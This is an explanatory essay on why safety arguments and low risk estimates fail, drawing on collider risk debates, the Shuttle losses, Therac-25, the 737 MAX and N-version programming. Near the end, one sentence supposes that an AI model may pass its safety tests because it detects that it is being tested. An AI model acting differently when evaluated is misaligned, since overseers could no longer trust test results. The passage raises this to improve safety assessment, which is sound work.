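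Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people can only observe a past in which their region of space survived. Even if this kind of collapse typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years, everyone alive to consider the question would live in a region that had been lucky. Our survival is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems that such collapses are rare. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had operated for five years before anyone noticed this flaw in the case for its safety.

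The flaw affects some of the evidence more than the rest. It barely weakens the supernova argument, because we can observe distant stars exploding and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise used other planets and old stars to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets and black holes. For the collapse of space, they used the date the Earth formed. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. They then assumed that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely as colliders to trigger one, which put the yearly risk from colliders below 1 in 10¹².

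Kent replied that this correction also contained an error. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005), he argued that a strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so the date of the Earth's formation doesn't show how common such disasters are. This objection is weaker for the collapse of space, which would destroy a region whether or not it had planets. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the Earth's age only for that case. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on Jaffe and colleagues' more cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten and the limit becomes 1 in 10 billion.

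### Several arguments about black holes

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN changed over time. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, which should make tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, but in 2004 a respected theorist questioned whether that happens. Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign of research that started from its conclusion, though it could also reflect scientists responding to new results. Either way, it is a reason not to underestimate the chance that the next argument is flawed.

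In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several arguments, each needed only if the earlier ones fail. They first argued that the black holes would evaporate. If they do not, most would carry an electric charge, which would slow even the fast ones made by cosmic rays enough to stop them inside the Earth. The Earth has survived, so the charged black holes are harmless.

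If black holes neither evaporate nor stay charged, their growth depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do serious harm. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are small, very dense stars, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every distance falls under at least one argument. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provided a further check.

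Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the worst case for each part of their argument. They assumed that black holes grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside stars. Fast growth is the pessimistic assumption for the Earth, but it would be optimistic in the argument from white dwarfs, because it would make the stars' survival look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

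Ord and colleagues praised this structure because a second argument can cover cases in which the first is flawed. The chance that both are flawed is the chance that the first is flawed times the chance that the second is flawed given that the first is. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If a flaw in the first would mean an even chance of a flaw in the second, the chance that both are flawed is one in 2,000, which is only half the chance that the first alone is flawed.

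It is therefore worth checking in detail whether the arguments are independent. Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets overlap, because the astronomical ones also need theory to interpret observations. For black holes, one such overlap is reassuring. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written by CERN's own review group, explained that a black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to the one that makes it evaporate. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably don't lose their charge either, and then the argument from the Earth's survival applies. Black holes could be dangerous only if they lost their charge but didn't evaporate.

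Mangano co-wrote the main paper and was also one of the five members of the group that checked and relied on it, so he might have missed the same mistake twice. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

A new machine may also need a new safety argument. Dar and colleagues calculated that their strangelet limit would be about 53,000 times weaker for the LHC's heavy-nucleus experiments, at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and advised finding a better limit. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

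### Three objections

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument can raise that estimate a great deal but can hardly lower it. Some people object that doubt could just as well lower the risk as raise it, which is true of middling probabilities. Doubt also lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose someone argues that a disaster is 99.9999% likely. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the disaster would be 50% likely in that case, the probability falls to 99.5%, and the chance of avoiding the disaster rises from one in a million to one in 200.

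A second objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed similarly joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of making "dragons that might eat us up". Johnson answers that quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance of almost anything, whereas the critics had described a particular way, consistent with existing theories, for the LHC to cause harm.

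The pencil reply doesn't settle cases with both a conceivable route to disaster and a real benefit. In those cases we have to weigh one against the other, and Kent accepts that basic research has some small chance of saving a great many lives. He also thinks that people give up too early on reducing the risk. He believes that more theoretical work and some careful preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the limits on the risk from RHIC before it ran at full power.

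Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the right estimate is then one in a billion with 90% probability and one in a million with 10% probability. The average is about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

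How much this matters depends on how low the risk has to be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity as fearmongering. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. An air crash kills at most a few hundred people, so he treats one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species.

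Price concludes that the two sides in such a debate have different burdens of proof. People who want to set the risk aside must show that it is extremely small, even allowing for the chance that they are wrong, while people who want others to take it seriously need only show that it isn't that small. This difference affects what we should do, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Price also considers the worry that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. He thinks this worry is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people have proposed are far from tiny.

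Kent's standard is much stricter. It starts from British guidelines on radioactive waste, under which a hazard was unacceptable if its chance of killing about five people was more than one in a million per year. Scaled up to the whole human population, the limit becomes about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 1 in 10²².

If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, it can meet Price's limit only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is less than 1 in 10,000. Kent's looser figure would require that chance to be below 1 in 10¹². It is hard to imagine evidence that could support such a number. Kent concedes that strict standards might rule out some interesting experiments, and thinks we may have to accept that.

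### What remains guesswork

Nobody has a good way to estimate P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Yet the result depends heavily on it, as we can see if we take Ord and colleagues' first example, keep the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and vary only this estimate.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
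|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without "some substantive argument". But many physicists would find 0.15%, or about 1 in 670, an absurdly high chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth if a paper about white dwarfs contained a mistake.

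The two sides may mean different things by A. If A is only the argument from white dwarfs, the theoretical reasons to expect black holes to evaporate still hold when A fails, and P(X | not A) can be very low. If A is the entire case for safety, it is less likely to fail, but if it does, those reasons fail too, and we are left with only what we would have believed about an unfamiliar machine before anyone studied it. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to say how much of the evidence A includes. Any argument they then give for a low P(X | not A) could also be flawed, so at some point they have to rely on judgement.

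## Safety margins and cautious assumptions that mislead

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people aboard each. Before both accidents, people at the agency saw signs of trouble and accepted them, partly because a number or a tool seemed to leave plenty of room for error.

### Challenger's eroded seals

The Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were made of stacked segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. On some flights the gas leaked past the rings or eroded them. On flight 51-C, a year before Challenger's last launch, the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed "a safety factor of three" when they considered whether Challenger was safe to fly.

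The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, objected that engineers use the term "safety factor" differently. Suppose they design a bridge to carry a certain load without damage, and choose beams that could carry three times as much. The extra strength allows for unexpected loads and flaws in the steel. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor at all, even though the bridge is still standing. The designers of the boosters hadn't intended the O-rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

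A safety factor compares the load a part can take with the largest load it is expected to bear. NASA officials used the erosion from an earlier flight as the largest load, but they had no reason to think it was the largest. Erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and nobody understood why.

Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, which analysts had fitted to data from a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve, so a ring could easily erode twice as much as predicted. That alone would reduce the safety factor of three to 1.5. The remaining margin had to cover every other uncertainty, including the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the joint's putty. Gas also sometimes blew past rings that had hardly eroded, so the depth of erosion didn't measure the whole danger. On 28 January 1986 hot gas escaped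 through a booster joint, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

Feynman found similar reasoning about the main engines. NASA's original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as it would allow in flight. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which inspectors had found a crack. Defenders of this limit said that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and that half of 3,800 is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 was more conservative than the rule required. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. About two thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks.

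NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The record of earlier rockets suggested a much higher risk, since 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for a mature rocket and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets carried no crew.

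Long afterwards, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A press report on collectSPACE, a site for space enthusiasts, gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By either account, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

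These estimates may be somewhat too high. If they were right, NASA had less than a 10% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without losing a Shuttle. Over the whole programme, it lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. But Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed study just before the accident, limited to the risks people then understood, would have found only about a fifth of the true risk.

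The claim of a threefold margin depended on the premise that the next flight would not erode a ring more than three times as deeply as flight 51-C had. Officials could have exposed this premise by asking how much erosion the design allowed (none), and then why the rings eroded on some flights and not others.

### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Shuttle was due to return 16 days later. It relied on tiles under the wings and reinforced carbon panels along their front edges to survive the heat of re-entry, so engineers had to judge whether the foam had broken through either.

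The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which carried out the official inquiry, reports that Boeing's analysts used a formula called Crater to estimate how deeply a piece of debris would penetrate a tile. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers called it conservative. For the piece that hit Columbia, it predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to extreme heat.

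The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overstated the damage in tests and did not account for a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tiles.

The dense layer was a good reason to expect a shallower hole, but the test record was much weaker evidence. The test pieces were at most 3 cubic inches, while the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed one would ever hit a Shuttle. Outside the tested range, Crater might have overstated or understated the damage.

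Even within that range, a tool that overstates damage is useful mainly for ruling damage out. If the calculated hole is shallow, the real one is shallower, but if the calculated hole goes through the tile, engineers can't tell whether the real one does unless they know how large the overstatement is. Columbia's engineers did not know the size of the overstatement for a block of foam that large.

Crater's warning was about the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the carbon panels at the front of the wing. The analysts assessed these panels with a similar formula, based on 1984 tests with ice. It predicted that debris hitting a panel at more than 15 degrees would break through, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive anyway, because foam is less dense than ice. But the ice in those tests was less than an inch across and under four inches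 long, while the foam weighed about 1.7 pounds, some twenty times as much as the ice. The tests were harsher than the real impact in density but milder in size, so they could not support an "even if" argument.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February. In findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the inquiry called NASA's tools for judging such damage, including Crater, inadequate.

The engineers' reassuring conclusion depended on the assumption that formulas based on small projectiles would still be conservative for a block of foam hundreds of times larger. Comparing the foam's size with the sizes tested would have exposed this assumption immediately. Photographs of the wing in orbit might have revealed the hole. NASA staff asked for photographs three times, but managers decided against it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody had fully explained to the managers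 how uncertain the damage analysis was.

### One pressure, two hazards

An assumption that is cautious about one hazard can be optimistic about another, as with the traffic figure for Yudkowsky's toll bridge. Nuclear engineers face this problem when they analyse a burst pipe.

When a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the cooling water turns to steam and fills the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The building could fail if the pressure rises too far, so the cautious assumption for this hazard is a high pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to assume whichever single equipment failure leads to the highest pressure. That failure might be a broken fan in the building's cooling system.

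But pumps also have to refill the reactor with water before its fuel overheats. Some of this water boils when it reaches the hot fuel, and the steam has to escape through the broken pipe into the building. If the pressure in the building is low, the steam expands more and escapes less easily, so it holds back the rising water. The cautious assumption for the fuel is therefore a low pressure. Assuming that a fan is broken is favourable here, because a working fan would lower the pressure. So the federal rule on emergency cooling requires analysts to assume that all the pressure-reducing equipment is working.

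The NRC (1975) issued separate guidance on calculating the *minimum* pressure for this purpose. Its staff could also run their own calculation to check whether a plant's operator had chosen a cautious enough figure. When the NRC (2007) revised its review plan, it kept the two analyses separate.

The upper-bound rule still works here, but analysts have to choose the high-risk values separately for each hazard. To bound the total risk, they can calculate the risk to the building at the highest plausible pressure and the risk to the fuel at the lowest, then add the two. The sum will be too high, since the pressure can't be at both extremes at once, but it is still an upper bound. If they used the highest pressure for both, they would bound only the risk to the building.

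An analysis like that would assume that higher pressure is always worse. An analyst could expose the mistake by repeating the cooling calculation at a lower pressure and checking whether the fuel gets hotter.

### When clean tests lower confidence

Engineers often support a safety claim with two lines of evidence, hoping one will hold if the other is flawed. Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled this approach mathematically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They imagined a software-based safety system, such as one that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, and the claim that it fails no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

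The two lines of evidence are a long series of tests without a failure and a formal verification, which checks that the program does what its written specification requires. The tests are informative only if the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, can detect a failure, and the verification is informative only if the specification is correct. Errors in the oracle and the specification are probably related, because people who misunderstand what the system should do may make the same mistake in both.

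Littlewood and Wright represent an expert's beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. A second line of evidence often reduces the expert's doubt about a claim. In one of their examples, each line alone leaves a 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but a smaller one than the expert would expect after treating the doubts as independent and multiplying them, which gives 1.4%.

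A second line of evidence helps less if the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together. In one example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The doubt left after both lines of evidence is 0.02% if the oracle would still be right in that case, but 9.8% if the oracle would be wrong too.

Good test results can even make the expert less confident. In one case, the expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

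This happens because the expert didn't expect the system to do so well. The example's numbers imply that a system built to a correct specification will typically fail about once in 2,500 uses. That easily satisfies the claim, but it means the expert expected about seven failures in the tests. A perfect record is therefore very unlikely if the oracle works, but certain if it is faulty, because Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure.

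| Possibility | Probability before the tests | Chance of a perfect record | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and oracle both right | 99.42% | 0.66% | 53.4% |
| Only the oracle wrong | 0.16% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Only the specification wrong | 0.008% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Both wrong | 0.41% | 100% | 33.3% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of all four products. The probability that both are wrong rises from less than half a percent to a third. This matters because the expert thinks a system built to a wrong specification would typically fail about a third of the time.

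The number of tests matters too. With the same starting beliefs, 1,000 clean tests would raise the doubt only from 0.4% to 0.6%, because a good system could easily pass that many.

A successful verification can also lower confidence. In another example, an expert starts out 80% confident, and 10,006 clean tests raise this to 99.96%. When the system then passes verification, confidence falls to 96.7%. The expert thinks that fewer than 1% of systems built to a correct specification are flawless, and that a system with flaws would almost never pass. But in the model, any system passes if the specification is wrong. Passing therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

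Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for numbers that would produce them. They concede that real experts may not hold such beliefs, and take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. They also proved that clean tests can never lower confidence that a system is perfect. A perfect system is certain to pass, so the probability of perfection after a clean record is the earlier probability divided by the chance of a clean record, which is at most 1.

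The size of the effect also depends on their assumption, which they call conservative, that a faulty oracle misses every failure. This is pessimistic about the oracle, and it makes a clean record much stronger evidence that the oracle is faulty. If a faulty oracle had only a 10% chance of producing a clean record, the expert in the table would end up about 94% confident instead of 66.8%.

The same issue arises for AI, where a model may pass its safety tests because it detects that it is being tested. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that developers might gain confidence in a claim by supporting it with several different arguments. Littlewood and Wright's results suggest that developers would first need to check whether one mistake could undermine all of those arguments.

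When engineers cite a clean test record as evidence of safety, they assume the tests would have caught a failure. They can check this by planting known faults and counting how many the tests detect. Writing down beforehand how many failures they expect also helps them notice when the tests find too few.

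## Assuming independent failures and a complete list of hazards

Very low risk figures often assume that failures are independent and that the list of hazards is complete. A reader who checks every input can miss both assumptions, because neither is an input. Two safeguards, or two lines of evidence, can share a flaw. If a hospital fills both of its backup generators from the same tank, one delivery of bad diesel can stop both. This is a common-cause failure, meaning that one event or flaw disables several safeguards at once. A calculation that treats the generators as independent leaves out this possibility.

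### Two backups and the beta factor

Suppose each generator fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

To allow for shared failures, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Let *q* be the chance that one generator fails on a given demand, and let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that a shared cause stops both generators is then β*q*. Each generator also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)*q*, and the chance that both do so on the same demand is the square of that. Apart from a negligible overlap,

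P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5%, the shared term is 50 in a million and the coincidence term is 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, or 51 times the figure for independent generators.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both generators fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | the same |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 2 times as high |
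| 1% | 11 in a million | 11 times as high |
| 5% | 51 in a million | 51 times as high |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 101 times as high |

The independence premise matters more when the generators are more reliable. If each failed only once in 10,000 demands, the probability of both failing, assuming independence, would fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 million. With β still at 5%, the real probability would fall only tenfold, to about 5 in a million, because nearly all of it comes from failures with a shared cause.

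A third generator on the same tank would help even less. If failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion, but the model gives 50 in a million, almost the same as for two. That estimate is too high because the model assumes that every shared cause stops all three generators. Nuclear analysts use versions with more parameters, in which a shared cause may disable only some of the equipment.

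Pessimistic failure rates for the individual generators can offset the mistake of assuming independence, but only if they are far too high. To reach 51 in a million, an analyst would have to set each generator's failure rate about seven times too high with two generators and 37 times too high with three.

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures and from what the safeguards have in common, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. For example, the same technician may service two pumps from different manufacturers and make the same mistake on both.

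### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so running a second copy doesn't protect against programming mistakes. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several people or teams write separate programs from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system takes a majority vote. If programmers who work apart make unrelated mistakes, two programs will rarely fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s engineers had used pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

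Knight and Leveson tested the premise directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students knew why independence mattered and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases.

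Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. Each program had to produce 241 results per case, and they counted any discrepancy as a failure. Since each case represented an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that a million cases amounted to about twenty years of use.

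Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 cases with two or more failures. Knight and Leveson ran a standard statistical test and got a score of 100.51, when any score above 2.33 would have let them reject independence with 99% confidence.

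A small fraction of shared failures was enough to produce this result. A typical program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and a typical pair failed together about 13 times, so β in the beta-factor model was only about 2%.

The programs had 45 faults between them, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is true in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so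 the students had not simply learned the same mistakes from one teacher. People who had never met probably made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at UCLA who championed N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, on a small problem, with too little testing. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment with six programs. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting those programs, only one pair was identical.

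Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested the six programs for independent failures. Counting identical faults does not test for this, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group studied 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence. That makes careless classroom work an unlikely explanation, although all of these experiments used students rather than professional programmers.

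Another critic's objection is harder to dismiss. A voting system gives a wrong answer only when a majority of the programs agree on it, but Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed in any way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Whether giving no answer is dangerous depends on the system. The Gothenburg signals safely turned red when the two programs disagreed, but an aircraft in flight may have no equivalent safe state.

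Voting still reduced failures substantially. On average, a single program failed about 70 times in 100,000, while three programs voting together failed about 4 times. But assuming independence would have predicted about 1 failure in a million for the three programs, which is more than thirty times too low. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that it might or might not hold for others.

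Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical software, testing cannot establish whether a particular system's programs fail independently. American aviation rules in practice allow a critical system no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test of ordinary length could show that failures of two programs coincide rarely enough. Butler and Finelli also found the other arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

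N-version programming is topical again because AI models have made programs easier to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. Knight and Leveson had 27 different authors, but if one model writes all the versions, they share an author as well as a specification. This is one more reason to measure how often the versions fail together before multiplying their failure probabilities.

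### The Therac-25 fault tree

Even a careful estimate of β covers only the failures the analyst thought to include. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records.

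AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced the number of programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They also assumed that computer errors are caused only by faulty components or by random disturbances from alpha particles or electromagnetic noise.

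The tree did contain boxes for computer failure. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and selecting the wrong mode 4 in a billion. AECL's report didn't justify either number. The boxes made the list of hazards look more complete than it was, since a reader who wondered about the computer would find it there with a tiny probability beside it.

The omission mattered more on the Therac-25 than it would have on the Therac-20, which had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that would stop a dangerous beam whatever its computer did. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One person had written that software over several years, reusing parts of an earlier machine's code. A quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning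 that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

After the accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had noticed them because the interlocks had prevented any injuries. The older machine's clean record was evidence that it was safe as a whole, but treating that record as evidence about the software would have been a mistake.

AECL still believed that an overdose was impossible after several had happened. It said so to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in February 1986 and to one in Tyler, Texas, the next month. It suggested that the Tyler hospital might have an electrical problem, but the hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient, and the hospital's report led to the discovery of a software fault.

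In a later analysis, the company did include software failures. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, it used a general rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, justified by the software's past performance. The company's report acknowledged that many of the results depended on this rate. The rate may have been no better founded than the earlier numbers, but readers could at least see it and dispute it.

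### Pilots as a safeguard on the 737 MAX

Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual in computer-related accidents. More often the program works as its designers specified, but they failed to consider some condition it would encounter. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading activated it on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

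*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American board that investigates transport accidents, describes how Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. Boeing's engineers assumed that MCAS would move the tail surface as far as it could. They tested this with pilots in a simulator and classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major hazard might give the crew more work or less control, but they would still be able to fly the aircraft.

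That classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would recognise the movement readily, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The analysis was therefore pessimistic about how far the stabiliser would move but optimistic about how pilots would respond.

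The simulator tests could not expose the problem because the engineers had moved the tail surface directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause it to move. On the real flights, the sensor activated MCAS, triggered the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

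This is also a common-cause failure. The pilots were the safeguard against MCAS, and the same broken sensor that set off MCAS gave them several other apparent problems to deal with. Multiplying the sensor's failure rate by the rate at which pilots respond too slowly would underestimate the risk if the second rate came from pilots who had nothing else to think about.

The US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had evidence against its assumption years earlier. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot did so in about that time with help from a colleague, while another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked in an email whether Boeing should use the more serious classification, since not all pilots might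 react quickly enough. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the ten-second case, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. A separate international review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times.

Boeing's engineers also considered repeated MCAS activations and decided that they were no worse than a single activation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that if the pilot did nothing to counter two activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

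The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault, switched off the electric motor and landed safely. But that crew countered several activations before switching the motor off, and they turned it back on once before switching it off for good. Because the hazard could destroy an aircraft, Boeing needed more than reason to think a good crew would probably cope. It needed evidence of how often crews would fail to cope with the whole set of alarms, and nobody had collected any.

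### Bugs in formally verified systems

A mathematical proof may avoid this problem, because it covers every case at once and needs no list of hazards. In formal verification, programmers can now write such a proof alongside the software and have a computer check every step. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research systems built this way, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems are notoriously hard to get right because they run on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when some of them crash or messages between them are lost.

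Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong answers, and others undermined the proofs themselves. None was in the code that carries out the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they spent more than eight months looking there too. They also reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols, so the proofs had prevented the kind of bug they were meant to prevent.

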